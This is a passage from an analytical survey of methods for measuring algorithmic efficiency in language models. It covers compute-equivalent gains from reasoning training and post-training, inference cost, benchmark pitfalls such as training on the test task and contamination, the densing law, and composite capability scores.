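For Epoch AI, Anson Ho and Arden Berg (2025) first applied this procedure to o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, which they assumed OpenAI had built from GPT-4o. On GPQA Diamond, a test of PhD-level multiple-choice science questions, GPT-4o would have needed about 9 times its pretraining compute to match o1 at o1's high reasoning setting. They repeated the calculation with two competition mathematics tests, MATH Level 5 and OTIS Mock AIME, and with other OpenAI reasoning models, and again found gains equivalent to around 10 times the pretraining compute.

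Few other model families had usable data. Qwen, DeepSeek and Grok had too few models to fit a curve, and Google's Gemini models had no compute estimates. Ho and Berg compared Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which can answer with or without extended reasoning. The gains ranged from 1 to 100, with a central estimate of about 10. They also depended on the test. With the largest reasoning budget, the gain on OTIS Mock AIME was four times the gain on GPQA Diamond.

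One version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet answers without extended reasoning, so Ho and Berg could try to separate the effect of training from the effect of longer answers. They divided the gain with extended reasoning by the gain without it and found that training and longer answers contributed about equally. Because gains multiply, an even split of a tenfold gain is a factor of about 3.2 from each.

Ho and Berg also found that about one in ten of the benchmarks Epoch AI tracks showed essentially no improvement from reasoning, while most of the others improved by more than 5 percentage points. Scores barely changed on GeoBench, in which a model guesses where someone took a photograph, or on a test of creative writing. They suspect that reasoning helps most where developers can automatically check answers and reward the right ones. This doesn't explain every case, because reasoning models also do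 well on AidanBench, which tests open-ended and creative answers. Since benchmarks in general favour questions with checkable answers, the share of real work that gains nothing from reasoning could be well above one in ten.

### Earlier post-training methods

Davidson and colleagues had already estimated gains for a range of methods in 2023, without running experiments. In most cases they found published results in which a small model with the method beat a larger model without it, and used the ratio of the two models' training compute as a lower bound on the gain. For example, a 6-billion-parameter model with a verifier (a second model that picks the best of 100 attempts) beat a 175-billion-parameter model on GSM8K. Most of the gains they found were more than fivefold, and many were more than twentyfold.

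| Method | Compute-equivalent gain | Extra training compute | Compute per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain-of-thought prompting | About 9 on GSM8K, less on some other tests | None | Up to 10 times |
| Toolformer (calculator, search engine and other tools) | Over 20 on facts, mathematics and dates; none on translation | 0.1% | Unchanged |
| Verifier choosing among 100 solutions | Over 26 on GSM8K | 0.05% | 200 times |
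| Minerva (fine-tuning on cleaned scientific papers) | About 5 on GSM8K, over 67 on harder mathematics | 10% | Unchanged |
| InstructGPT (instruction tuning and human feedback) | Over 3,900 at following instructions, over 130 on three tests, none on many others | 0.3% | Unchanged |

InstructGPT's gain ranges from none to nearly 4,000-fold depending on the test, so a post-training gain means little unless the test is named. Davidson and colleagues call the top figure overly optimistic. It comes from the preferences of human raters, which OpenAI trained the model to satisfy.

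### Where the conversion goes wrong

Outsiders usually have to guess which base model a reasoning model came from. Ho and Berg treat Claude 3.7 Sonnet as Claude 3.5 Sonnet with reasoning training because Anthropic called the version without extended reasoning an upgrade of the older model. If Anthropic also improved the pretraining, their estimate of the gain from reasoning training also includes the gain from better pretraining. They consider their pairing of o3 with GPT-4o the most speculative, since OpenAI may have started from GPT-4.1 instead.

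A reasoning model also tends to score higher than any model used to fit the curve, so the researcher has to extend the sigmoid beyond the data. The table shows the effect, in the invented example, of fitting a steepness of 1.2 instead of the true 1.5.

| Reasoning model's score | Gain with the true curve | Gain with the flatter curve |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | 2.9 | 3.8 |
| 85% | 8.4 | 14 |
| 95% | 57 | 158 |

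Real estimates can be much further off. For Minerva on the MATH benchmark, Davidson and colleagues' lower bound is a gain equivalent to 67 times the training compute. When they fitted a straight line to scores against the logarithm of compute, they got 1,700 times, and 1.2 million times once the model could also take a majority vote over many answers. They judged some of these figures implausibly high. Ho and Berg add that a very large gain corresponds to a training run nobody could carry out, because there isn't enough text.

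The baseline may also be weak. If extra pretraining barely improves a score, even a modest enhancement looks equivalent to a huge increase in compute. Chain-of-thought prompting looked especially good when compared against PaLM, whose largest version was trained on too little text for its size. Davidson and colleagues found smaller gains with newer models.

Progress in pretraining causes an error in the opposite direction. A family's later models usually have better recipes as well as more compute, but the fitted curve attributes the whole improvement to compute. Suppose that each tenfold increase in compute came with a recipe 4 times as efficient, so that effective compute rose 40-fold. A reasoning method with a true 40-fold gain would then appear to have a tenfold gain. Ho and Berg acknowledge that they may have underestimated the gain for this reason.

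These errors are too large for a difference such as that between 9 and 15 to be reliable. They cast less doubt on the broader finding that reasoning training was worth several times the pretraining compute on mathematics and science tests, because that result appeared in two companies' models and on three benchmarks.

### Longer answers cost compute at every use

A compute-equivalent gain counts only training compute. If a model must generate 30 times as many tokens to reach its score, the gain excludes that extra inference compute, even though users pay for it each time they use the model.

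Toby Ord, in *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling* (2025), argues that most of the improvement comes from longer answers. Using Epoch AI's data on the same two Claude models, he plotted Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score against the length of its answers, drew a line through the points, and measured how far Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell below the line at its own answer length. That distance is the part of the gain that needs no extra tokens, and the rest comes from longer answers.

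| Benchmark | Points gained at equal length | Points gained from longer answers | Share from longer answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH Level 5 | 6 | 28 | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond | 9 | 15 | 63% |
| OTIS Mock AIME | 4 | 45 | 92% |

Ho and Berg found an even split in the same models, partly because they attributed the benefit of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's longer output to training. Even without extended reasoning, the model writes two to three times as much as its predecessor. Ord attributes that benefit to length instead. He also measures the shares in percentage points, while Ho and Berg measure them in compute.

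Ord's calculation shows that the gain at equal length was small, but it doesn't show that longer answers would have helped without the training. He says that reinforcement learning taught the model to use them. To separate the effect of training from the effect of length, researchers would have to give the older model the same number of tokens, for instance by taking a vote over many attempts, and measure its performance.

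Whether reasoning training saves compute overall depends on how many answers the model generates. Suppose a model with 100 billion parameters took 10^25 FLOP to train. At 2 FLOP per parameter per token, a 500-token answer takes 10^14 FLOP, and a reasoned answer 30 times as long takes 3 × 10^15. Suppose also that reasoning training adds 1% to the training compute and has a compute-equivalent gain of 10, so a larger model that gives short answers would need 10^26 FLOP of training to reach the same scores. With the same number of training tokens per parameter, that model would have about 316 billion parameters and use 3.2 × 10^14 FLOP per answer. The reasoning model uses less compute in total, including training, up to about 33 billion answers, and more after that. A service that answers a billion questions a day would pass that point in about a month.

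*Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026) uses benchmark data to estimate how many extra tokens make up for less training compute. To match the GPQA Diamond score of the best models in one band of training compute, the best models with a tenth of the compute needed 1.6 million tokens instead of 111,300. That is 14 times as many, although the article gives the ratio as 1.4 orders of magnitude, or about 25 times. Models with less training compute are often smaller and use less compute per token, so inference compute may increase by a smaller factor than the number of tokens. Extra tokens can make up for only a limited amount of training compute, because scores stop rising after a certain number of tokens.

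The gain from each additional token also differs by task. Ruiloba Portilla compared two OpenAI models released together, one trained with 9 times the compute of the other. On SciCode, a test of scientific programming, the larger model gained about 5 times as much per additional token, but on tau2-bench the smaller model gained more.

### Does the cost of use matter?

In *Catch-up algorithmic progress might actually be 60× per year*, Scher (2025) includes reasoning models in an estimate based on training compute alone. Replying to a critical comment on the post, he compares reasoning to the Transformer, arguing that later models use reasoning because it is an advance, so it should count. He concedes that longer answers may substitute for training compute in a way that makes the comparison unfair.

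The critic agrees with him that today's tasks cost very little in absolute terms, so the price would hardly matter if one of them were catastrophically dangerous. But the critic thinks cost does matter for ordinary, economically useful work. Both positions are reasonable because they concern different uses. If reasoning raises the price of an answer from 1 cent to 30 cents, the increase is trivial for someone replacing an hour of an engineer's time but prohibitive for a free search engine.

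Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* objects to how people interpret rising token counts. A model that completes a ten-hour job will write more than one that completes a one-hour job, just as a person would spend more time on it. The essay therefore proposes measuring a model's cost as a fraction of what a human would charge for the same task. Its author suspects that most progress in 2025 came from larger tasks at a similar fraction of human cost, but the essay's plots use invented data, so they aren't evidence for this. The objection doesn't apply to Ord's table, where both models answered the same questions and only the length of the answers changed.

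The cost of reaching a given level also falls after a model first reaches it. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) gives the example of scoring about 27% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens to do this in April 2025, and GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million that December. GPT-5.2 costs more per token, so the total cost fell only about 3-fold in eight months, or 5-fold a year. The newsletter estimates very roughly that such costs generally fall 5- to 10-fold a year. An efficiency estimate that compares new and old reasoning models at equal scores should therefore report tokens per answer for both, since the newer model may need less of each kind of compute.

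### Efficiency or new abilities

In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Steve Byrnes classes human feedback, reasoning and tools as changes that "are not really quantifiable as" efficiency. He considers them important but thinks they have little to do with the claim that the compute needed for a fixed result halves every few months.

One commenter replies that these gains can be quantified, because a small model with post-training matches a much larger base model on benchmarks. The commenter adds that reinforcement learning made advanced mathematics and tool use possible, when both had been far out of reach for GPT-3 and GPT-4. This second point supports Byrnes, because if no feasible base model could do a task, there is no larger base model to match and the compute-equivalent gain is undefined.

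Davidson and colleagues gave no figure for most agents, programs that let a model run code, browse the web and keep notes, because a bare language model can't do these things at any size. Epoch AI's newsletter likewise says that reinforcement learning lets a model complete some tasks that it previously could not complete with any amount of inference compute.

The disagreement can be settled one benchmark at a time. On GPQA Diamond, scores rose with pretraining compute before reasoning models existed, and o1's score falls on that trend at a point not far beyond the largest models in its family, so a compute-equivalent gain of about 9 is meaningful. On a test where every base model scores zero, post-training has added an ability, and a reported gain of 1,000 reflects the shape of a fitted curve.

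Byrnes's narrower claim is better supported. The 8-month halving time of Ho and colleagues comes from perplexity, so neither reasoning nor instruction tuning can explain it. The commenter instead argues that because only pretraining lowers perplexity, perplexity is no longer an adequate measure of progress now that developers put so much effort into reasoning. The look-up method in Davidson and colleagues' survey shows that pretraining is not quite the only way to lower perplexity, but the commenter's conclusion is right for anyone who wants to know how much compute a useful model needs.

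### Efficiency within reinforcement learning

Comparing two reasoning recipes, instead of comparing one with a base model, avoids the problem of new abilities. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) compares recipes this way, using more than 400,000 GPU-hours. It fits a sigmoid to scores against the compute spent on reinforcement learning, which separates how fast a recipe improves from the score at which it levels off. Some choices changed the final level, but others, such as the order of the training problems, mostly changed the speed.

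A compute-equivalent gain between two training recipes exists only at scores both can reach. If both level off at 70% and one reaches every score with half the compute, its gain is 2 throughout. If one levels off at 60% and the other at 70%, the gain is undefined above 60%, because the first recipe cannot reach those scores with any amount of compute.

The base model also affects the gains from reinforcement learning. *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2025) trained models of 0.5 to 72 billion parameters on mathematical reasoning and found that larger models learned more efficiently, with smaller improvements beyond 32 billion. At equal compute, the 32-billion model initially outperformed the 72-billion model because it could complete more training steps. A better reinforcement-learning result may therefore come from the recipe or from the size of the base model,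 so a fair comparison of recipes has to use the same base model.

It is much less certain how quickly these recipes are improving. Ord's *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* estimates that matching the benefit of 100 times more inference compute takes 10,000 times more reinforcement-learning compute. The figure comes largely from two charts that OpenAI published with o1. On a mathematics exam, 100 times more inference compute raised the score from about 20% to 80%, while 100 times more training compute raised it from about 33% to 66%. Since the gain from training was roughly half as large, the same improvement would take a second 100-fold increase, or 10,000 times the compute in total.

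Epoch AI notes that the charts have few data points and no numbers on their compute axes. It also cites much smaller experiments in which one reinforcement-learning recipe had more than twice the slope of another. If a new recipe doubled the slope in Ord's calculation, his figure of 10,000 would fall to 100, so the figure describes OpenAI's early recipes better than it describes reinforcement learning in general.

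No one has turned results like these into a reliable yearly rate. According to Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, no existing estimate of efficiency progress fully captures post-training, and developers disclose too little about their post-training compute for outsiders to fit a trend. The article's own estimate of 10-fold progress a year includes post-training, but it is a guess, with an 80% interval from 2- to 50-fold.

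## Measuring efficiency on a single benchmark

A benchmark score reflects everything a developer did to a model, including post-training, so a compute-equivalent gain measured on a single benchmark can include improvements that a loss-based gain misses. However, the measured gain also depends on how the researcher runs the test and how much each model was trained for it.

### Image recognition

Researchers first used this method on image recognition. In 2020, Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown of OpenAI measured how much training compute neural networks needed to match AlexNet, a network from 2012, on ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs. AlexNet took about 2.7 × 10^17 FLOP to train, and its top five guesses included the correct label for 79.1% of the photographs. By 2019, a network called EfficientNet-b0 matched that accuracy with about 6 × 10^15 FLOP, or 44 times less. Over those seven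 years, the compute needed fell about 1.7-fold a year, halving roughly every 15 months.

OpenAI found faster rates on other tasks, but over shorter periods. On an English-to-French translation test, a 2017 system beat the score of a 2014 system with 61 times less compute, a gain of 3.9-fold a year. Matching the higher score of a 2016 system took 9 times less compute one year later, so the yearly rate on the same test more than doubled when the target score changed. In the most extreme case, a second version of OpenAI Five, a system that plays the video game Dota 2, surpassed the first with a fifth of the compute three months later. At that rate, the gain over a year would be 625-fold. Each of these figures comes from comparing only two systems, so it depends heavily on which two the researcher picks.

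A 2022 study by Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu fitted a statistical model to many ImageNet networks instead of tracking the one that needed the least compute to reach a fixed score. It estimated that the compute needed for a given score halves every 9 months, with a 95% interval of 4 to 25 months. This equals a 2.5-fold efficiency gain per year, with an interval of 1.4- to 8-fold, which is wide enough that the two studies do not conflict.

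Unlike most language benchmarks, ImageNet came with its own training set. This was an advantage because the networks were all trained on the same photographs.

### Choosing a test

Developers choose the text their language models train on, and a researcher comparing these models must make several decisions before looking at any scores.

Every model in the comparison should score above chance and below the ceiling. *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2024) found that no model in the Pythia family beat chance on MMLU or GSM8K, so neither benchmark could show whether a large Pythia model was better than a small one.

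Multiple-choice scores also need a correction for guessing, usually (score − chance) / (1 − chance). This turns 62.5% into 50% on a four-option exam and into 58% on a ten-option exam. Omitting the correction also distorts the compute estimate. In the invented exam from the reasoning example, accuracy is 0.25 + 0.75 · σ(1.5 · log10(C / 10^25)), so the old recipe scores 38.7% at 10^24 FLOP and 62.5% at 10^25. A researcher who fits a sigmoid that starts at zero to those two points will conclude that a score of 85% takes 18 times as much compute as a score of 62.5%, when it actually takes 8.4 times as much.

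Whether a benchmark shows an efficiency gain can depend on the prompt format. A multiple-choice prompt lists the options and asks for a letter. A cloze prompt shows only the question, and the evaluator checks which option's text the model assigns the highest probability. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues compared models trained before and after November 2023 in both formats, adjusting for training compute. On ARC-Challenge and HellaSwag, which normally use cloze prompts, the newer models had no significant advantage. When the researchers rewrote the same questions as multiple choice, the newer models were well ahead. On MMLU, which normally uses multiple choice, switching to cloze prompts almost eliminated the newer models' lead. An efficiency gain computed from these scores would be close to 1 with cloze prompts and well above 1 with multiple choice, for the same models and questions.

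Cloze prompts are better for measuring knowledge, because a multiple-choice prompt also tests whether the model can handle lettered options. Small models often cannot, and tend to answer "A" whatever the question. Multiple choice might still be better for a study of finished products, but the study has to use the same format for every model.

The models should also all be base models or all be post-trained. Otherwise, only some of the scores will include the gain from post-training.

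### What a one-point scoring error does

As in the earlier example of the 400-question exam, scoring errors distort the compute estimate most near chance and near the ceiling. The slope of the sigmoid gives the size of the effect. Let s be the score after the correction for guessing, r the chance level and b the steepness of the curve. For each tenfold increase in compute, accuracy rises at a rate of

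(1 − r) · b · s · (1 − s)

An error in accuracy shifts the estimated logarithm of compute by that error divided by this rate. The product s(1 − s) is 0.25 in the middle of the curve and approaches zero at both ends. The table shows the effect of a score that is one percentage point too high on the invented exam.

| True score | Corrected for guessing | Compute estimate is too high by a factor of |
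|---|---|---|
| 27% | 2.7% | 1.9 |
| 30% | 6.7% | 1.4 |
| 62.5% | 50% | 1.1 |
| 90% | 86.7% | 1.2 |
| 95% | 93.3% | 1.4 |
| 98% | 97.3% | 3.0 |

In the middle of the curve, a one-point error in the score changes the estimate by less than the uncertainty in most compute figures, but at 98% it triples the estimate. Real benchmarks often have larger errors than this. For example, a score of 50% on a test with 1,000 questions has a standard error of 1.6 points.

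### The best attainable score at each level of compute

The largest study of how benchmark scores relate to training compute is *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* by Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026). They asked what score a developer can expect from a given pretraining budget after good post-training. They took results for about 5,000 models from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of models with downloadable weights, and tested roughly 2,000 more. They counted only pretraining compute, so all models built on the same base model have the same compute figure.

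At each level of compute, Zhang and colleagues estimated the 98th percentile of scores, the score that only 2% of models exceed. They fitted a sigmoid, penalizing each point a model scored above the curve 49 times as heavily as each point a model scored below it, so the best models determine where the curve lies.

Zhang and colleagues had good reasons not to use the single best score. The maximum tends to rise as more people submit models, even if training recipes haven't improved, and it can depend on a single outlier. One version of Llama 3.2 1B, whose name begins with "Benchmaxx", scored 83% on BBH, while the next-best model with the same base scored 36%. They did not investigate the cause, but a real improvement in training would probably have appeared in more than one model.

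To test whether the curves moved, they divided the leaderboard models into four periods. The first ended in June 2024, and the other three were successive quarters up to March 2025. They fitted a curve to each period and counted how many models in the next period exceeded it.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Attainable score at 10^24 FLOP | Change between periods |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | Academic and professional knowledge, with ten options | 56.3% | Stable |
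| GPQA | PhD-level science | 42.4% | Stable |
| BBH | Varied reasoning problems | 70.0% | Stable |
| MuSR | Reasoning in several steps | 53.5% | Stable |
| IFEval | Following precise instructions | 82.8% | Some rise, mainly early |
| MATH Level 5 | Hard competition mathematics | 53.9% | Rising |

If the attainable score at fixed compute does not change between two periods, the compute-equivalent gain is 1. Taken literally, these results mean that recipes for open models became more efficient on the tests of hard mathematics and, for a while, instruction following, but not on the other four tests.

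The comparison between quarters is too weak to support that reading alone. Zhang and colleagues call a curve stable if the share of models below it stays within 2 percentage points of the intended 98%, so up to 4% of new models can exceed a stable curve, twice the intended 2%. The interval between periods is also short. If efficiency doubled every 8 months, it would grow only 1.3-fold in a quarter, which would raise a mid-range score on the invented exam by about 3 points.

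Many models in later periods are also new only in their post-training. Llama 3 8B was the base of 167 models in the first period and 197 in the last. A better pretraining recipe cannot raise the scores of models that start from the same base.

The additional models that Zhang and colleagues tested are a stronger check because they extend to March 2026. The best scores among them mostly stayed below the curves fitted to the leaderboard, again except in mathematics. At 2.8-fold a year, the rate from the standard loss-based estimate, one year of progress would add about 12 points in the middle of the invented exam, which should be noticeable. The sample still leans towards older base models, as only 171 of the 1,346 additional models in the paper's breakdown belong to the newer Qwen3, Gemma 3 and SmolLM3 families.

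Another explanation for the stability is that developers now train small models on far more text than is compute-optimal, as Meta did with Llama 3 8B. Recipes could therefore have improved without raising the score at a given level of compute. To isolate the effect of the recipe, a researcher would have to compare models with similar numbers of tokens per parameter.

In mathematics, the curve rose mainly for models with high training compute and showed little sign of improvement at smaller budgets, so the compute budget has to be specified with any estimate here too.

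These curves were fitted only to open models. If the developers of closed models have better recipes, their models' attainable scores lie above the curves. Zhang and colleagues fitted GPQA Diamond scores for closed models with known compute and found that a sigmoid worked about as well as a more flexible curve. But in the same kind of data, scores on MATH Level 5 and a mock version of the AIME, an American mathematics competition, had no visible relation to pretraining compute. Ho and Berg could convert such scores into compute because they used mostly one company's models, but across companies there may be no relation on which to base the conversion.

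### Base models against the attainable score

Zhang and colleagues also compared base models with the curve for post-trained ones. Base models were already close to the attainable score on MMLU-Pro but far below it on MATH Level 5 and IFEval, where post-training raised scores the most.

The choice between base and post-trained models is therefore minor for an efficiency estimate on a knowledge test and major for one on mathematics.

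Post-trained models are more practical for measuring efficiency because the best post-trained scores rose much more consistently with compute. Among base models, one with more compute often scored lower than one with less, so a single score could correspond to several levels of compute.

An older version of the leaderboard shows why a benchmark needs room for scores to improve. By the third period that Zhang and colleagues examined, scores had levelled off on all six of its tests. On all but MMLU, extra compute brought little or no improvement, and an efficiency gain cannot be calculated from a curve that flat.

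### Equivalent model size and the densing law

The result changes if the researcher fixes the number of parameters instead of the compute. For a model with 13 billion parameters, Zhang and colleagues estimate that the attainable score on MMLU-Pro rose from 15% at the earliest date in their data to 52% at the latest. On MATH Level 5, it rose from 3% to 94%. These estimates cover a longer period than the comparison between quarters, which explains some of the difference. Training data probably explains another part, because a developer can train a model of the same size on ten times as much text, using ten times the compute.

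The best-known rate of this kind comes from Xiao, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *Densing Law of LLMs*. They define a model's "capability density" as the number of parameters a reference model would need to match its score, divided by the number it actually has. A model with 4 billion parameters that performs like a reference model with 12 billion has a density of 3. The calculation has four steps:

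1. Train reference models with 5 million to 800 million parameters and fit a law that predicts their loss on benchmark answers from their size and number of training tokens.
2. Fit a sigmoid from that loss to benchmark scores, using larger models that perform above chance.
3. Convert the score of the model under study into a loss, and the loss into a number of parameters, assuming 1 trillion training tokens.
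4. Divide the result by the model's actual number of parameters.

Xiao and colleagues applied this to 29 open base models and five benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and programming. The highest density doubled about every 3.3 months after February 2023. A journal version followed in 2025, and *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) gives the law's doubling time as about 3.5 months. At these rates, density increases about 12-fold and 11-fold a year, respectively.

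Growth in density is a rate of progress per parameter, which can differ greatly from the rate per unit of training compute. Xiao and colleagues attribute this growth largely to more and better pretraining data. Better data can save compute, but training on more data requires more of it. Llama 1 was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens and Llama 3 on 15 trillion. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that Llama 3 8B performs about as well as Llama 2 70B, with similar pretraining compute. That is nearly a ninefold improvement by the logic of density, but hardly any improvement per unit of training compute.

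The ninefold figure is more useful to someone who pays to run models, because a smaller model costs less per answer. But an 11-fold yearly rate of density growth and a 2.8-fold rate derived from loss measure different things, so comparing them directly is a mistake.

The conversion also extrapolates far beyond the reference models. The largest was trained on about 50 billion tokens, and step 3 assumes 20 times as many. Scores near either end of the sigmoid add the errors described above, and the second conversion, from loss to parameters, can enlarge them.

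*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* tested the law on factual recall, using 100 open models released between September 2023 and June 2026. A tenfold increase in parameters raised accuracy by about 15 percentage points. If density doubled every 3.5 months, accuracy at a fixed model size should have risen by about 15 points a year. The measured trend was about 1.6 points a year, statistically indistinguishable from zero.

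The result shows that the doubling time in the densing law is not a general property of language models. A small model can apparently improve at reasoning much more easily than it can store more facts. Calling the result a falsification of the law, as the paper does, is too strong, because Xiao and colleagues never measured density on a test of pure recall and warned that the growth rate depends on the benchmarks.

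### Training on the test task

The most serious objection to measuring efficiency with benchmarks is that newer models' training often prepares them for the benchmarks. Some developers mix instruction data into pretraining. The developers of StableLM 2 rewrote part of its pretraining text to resemble question answering, and Google and Meta chose the data for Gemma and Llama 3 partly by testing different mixtures on benchmarks. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues call such practices "training on the test task", which means using data that resembles a benchmark's questions but not the questions themselves. They do not consider it cheating, but it complicates any comparison between generations of models, such as comparing GPT-3 with gpt-oss-20b on MMLU.

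To measure the effect, they evaluated 56 base models with 70 million to 70 billion parameters and fitted this equation to the scores:

A = α · max(0, log C − c) + θN + r

A is accuracy, C is pretraining compute, r is the chance level and c is the point at which scores start to rise above chance. N is 1 for models trained after November 2023 and 0 for older ones, so θ is the newer models' average advantage at equal compute. This advantage was about 7 percentage points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K.

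They then trained every model on the same practice questions and tested it again. The practice set had about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks for MMLU, and about 600,000 mathematics problems for GSM8K. Each model was trained on the full set three times, which took very little compute compared with pretraining. The older models improved much more than the newer ones, and the newer models' advantage disappeared. In a more flexible version of the regression, that advantage was −0.4 points on MMLU and 0.0 on GSM8K, with standard errors of 0.9 and 3.2.

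The larger standard error is consistent with a real advantage of about 6 points on GSM8K. In the middle of the invented exam, 6 points correspond to 1.6 times the compute, so the experiment does not rule out a modest gain in efficiency. But it shows that most of the original 19 points probably came from practice.

A second experiment supports this explanation. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues trained some of the older models on the task but not others, which produced a gap much like the one between old and new models. When they then trained both groups on the task, the gap closed. The results with cloze prompts also make memorization an unlikely cause, since a model that had memorized MMLU answers should keep some of its advantage when the format changes.

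Before practice, the older models needed about 10^22 FLOP of pretraining to rise above chance on MMLU. After 64,000 practice examples, they needed about 6 × 10^20, or one-seventeenth as much. A new recipe that included such practice could show a similar efficiency gain even if the rest of it was no better than the old one.

Practice also makes the measurement easier. It brings small models above chance, and it made MMLU scores follow training compute more closely. A straight-line fit against log compute explained 95% of the variation in scores, up from 63%.

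Some progress remained after the adjustment. When Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues plotted the best score at each level of compute, the area between the old and new frontiers shrank to about a sixth of its original size. The compute-equivalent gain may not have shrunk by the same proportion, because the area combines accuracy with the logarithm of compute.

Harder benchmarks gave mixed results. The newer models' advantage disappeared on GPQA and MuSR, and on BBH it fell by 40% and was no longer statistically significant. It remained significant on MMLU-Pro, where it fell by only 19%, to 2.4 points, and on MATH Level 5, where it fell by 33%. The practice questions matched these two tests less closely. Most had four options, while MMLU-Pro has ten, and the mathematics problems used less of MATH's equation formatting. When the researchers cut MMLU-Pro to four options, the remaining advantage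 fell to 1.6 points and was no longer significant. Poorly matched practice could therefore plausibly explain the remaining advantage, but the results would look much the same if the newer models had really improved.

The method may also remove some real progress. Part of the mathematics practice came from a dataset published in 2024, after all the older models had been trained. If making better training data counts as an advance, the experiment gave the older models that advance before finding that they had caught up. The result shows that the newer models' advantage is easy to reproduce now, but developers may not have been able to reproduce it in 2022.

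### Later adjustments and contamination checks

Giving every model the same training for each task before testing is now called "train-before-test". A 2025 study by Guanhua Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt found that related benchmarks often rank the same models differently, but that the rankings agree much better under train-before-test. This is what one would expect if unequal training for the tasks causes much of the disagreement.

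Many benchmarks have no suitable training data. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) gets around this by training each model on a single example from the benchmark and then applying reinforcement learning on the remaining questions. The rankings on GSM8K and MathQA, another mathematics test, became much more consistent. The method was also more stable than ordinary fine-tuning on a reasoning benchmark. However, the models are scored on the same questions they practised on. This is acceptable for ranking models that all receive the same treatment, but the adjusted scores no longer measure performance on unseen questions.

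Contamination, where test questions end up in the training data, is a separate problem that a developer can check for directly. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) compares 1,535 training tasks with 3,251 test items from 12 groups of benchmarks to find identical passages, near-duplicates and paraphrased tasks. This kind of check is not designed to catch thousands of original problems written in the style of the test, and outsiders can't run it on a model whose training data is secret.

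Outsiders can use scores to test for contamination. Zhang and colleagues compared results on AIME 2025, whose questions became public in February 2025, with results on MATH-500, an older test. If later models had trained on the AIME questions, they should do better on AIME than their MATH-500 scores predict. Across 90 results, models released after the questions became public did slightly better than predicted, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.15). Modest contamination is still possible. The comparison also cannot detect general training in competition mathematics, because that would raise both scores.

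### Whether practice counts as progress

The reply to the objection is that users benefit from models trained for the tasks they care about. If a new recipe matches the old one on medical questions with a tenth of the compute, the efficiency gain is real even if it comes entirely from medical training data, because choosing data for a purpose is part of a training recipe.

*Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) openly ranks web documents by their similarity to benchmark examples and uses the ranking to select pretraining data. Even the top-ranked documents are only moderately similar to the examples, scoring about 0.5 on a scale where 1 is the closest possible match. A model trained on them mostly learns from related material, which should also help it answer related questions outside the benchmark.

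This reply is weaker when the practice teaches only the format. Removing the letters from the answer options eliminated most of the newer models' advantage on MMLU, and few users need a model to answer lettered multiple-choice questions. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues suspect that data described as high-quality often improves benchmark scores because it contains more examples of the test task. They point out that the DataComp-LM project produced its best dataset with a filter that used a popular post-training dataset as its example of good text. This effect may therefore explain part of the 6.6-fold reduction in compute relative to Llama 3 8B, in addition to the part that comes from Llama's long, compute-intensive training.

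Each side's measure suits a different use of the model. Suppose the old recipe needs 10^23 FLOP to score 60% on a test and the new recipe needs 10^22, a 10-fold gain in efficiency. If both models get the same amount of practice on similar questions before the test, the old recipe needs only 2 × 10^22 FLOP to match the new one, and the gain falls to 2-fold. The 10-fold figure is right for a customer who will use the model as it comes on questions like those in the test. A company that fine-tunes the model on its own examples would save only a factor of 2. The 2-fold figure is also the safer guide to tasks that developers have not trained for, although testing the models on those tasks would be better than relying on either figure.

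## Measuring efficiency with composite scores

Benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years, according to Epoch AI, so there are few on which several generations of models all score above chance and below the maximum. A composite score combines results from many benchmarks, which lets researchers compare models too far apart in ability for any single benchmark.

Epoch AI's scores on three mathematics tests show the problem. A dash means that its table has no score.

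| Model | Release | GSM8K | OTIS Mock AIME | FrontierMath |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | July 2023 | 17% | – | – |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 92% | 1% | – |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (extended reasoning) | February 2025 | – | 53% | 3% |
| GPT-5 (medium reasoning) | August 2025 | – | 87% | 25% |

No test here covers all four models. But GPT-4 has scores on both GSM8K and the mock AIME, and comparing them shows how much harder the mock AIME is. With enough such overlaps, a researcher can place all the models on one scale.

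### Averages and fitted scales

The simplest composite is an average. Version 5.0.1 of the Intelligence Index from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests language models, is a weighted average of nine evaluations in four categories (knowledge work, coding, science and general). Each category counts for 25% of the score. In Raschka's example, Mistral Large 4 scores 40.6, 18.9, 13.0 and 31.7 in the four categories, for an overall score of 26.0.

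An average score is easy to understand, but its scale depends on which tests are in it. Suppose a model scores 80% on an easy test and 20% on a hard one, for an average of 50%. If the publisher replaces the easy test with another hard one where the model also scores 20%, the average drops to 20% even though the model hasn't changed.

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) avoids this by estimating how hard each test is. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula:

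score = σ(α · (C − D))

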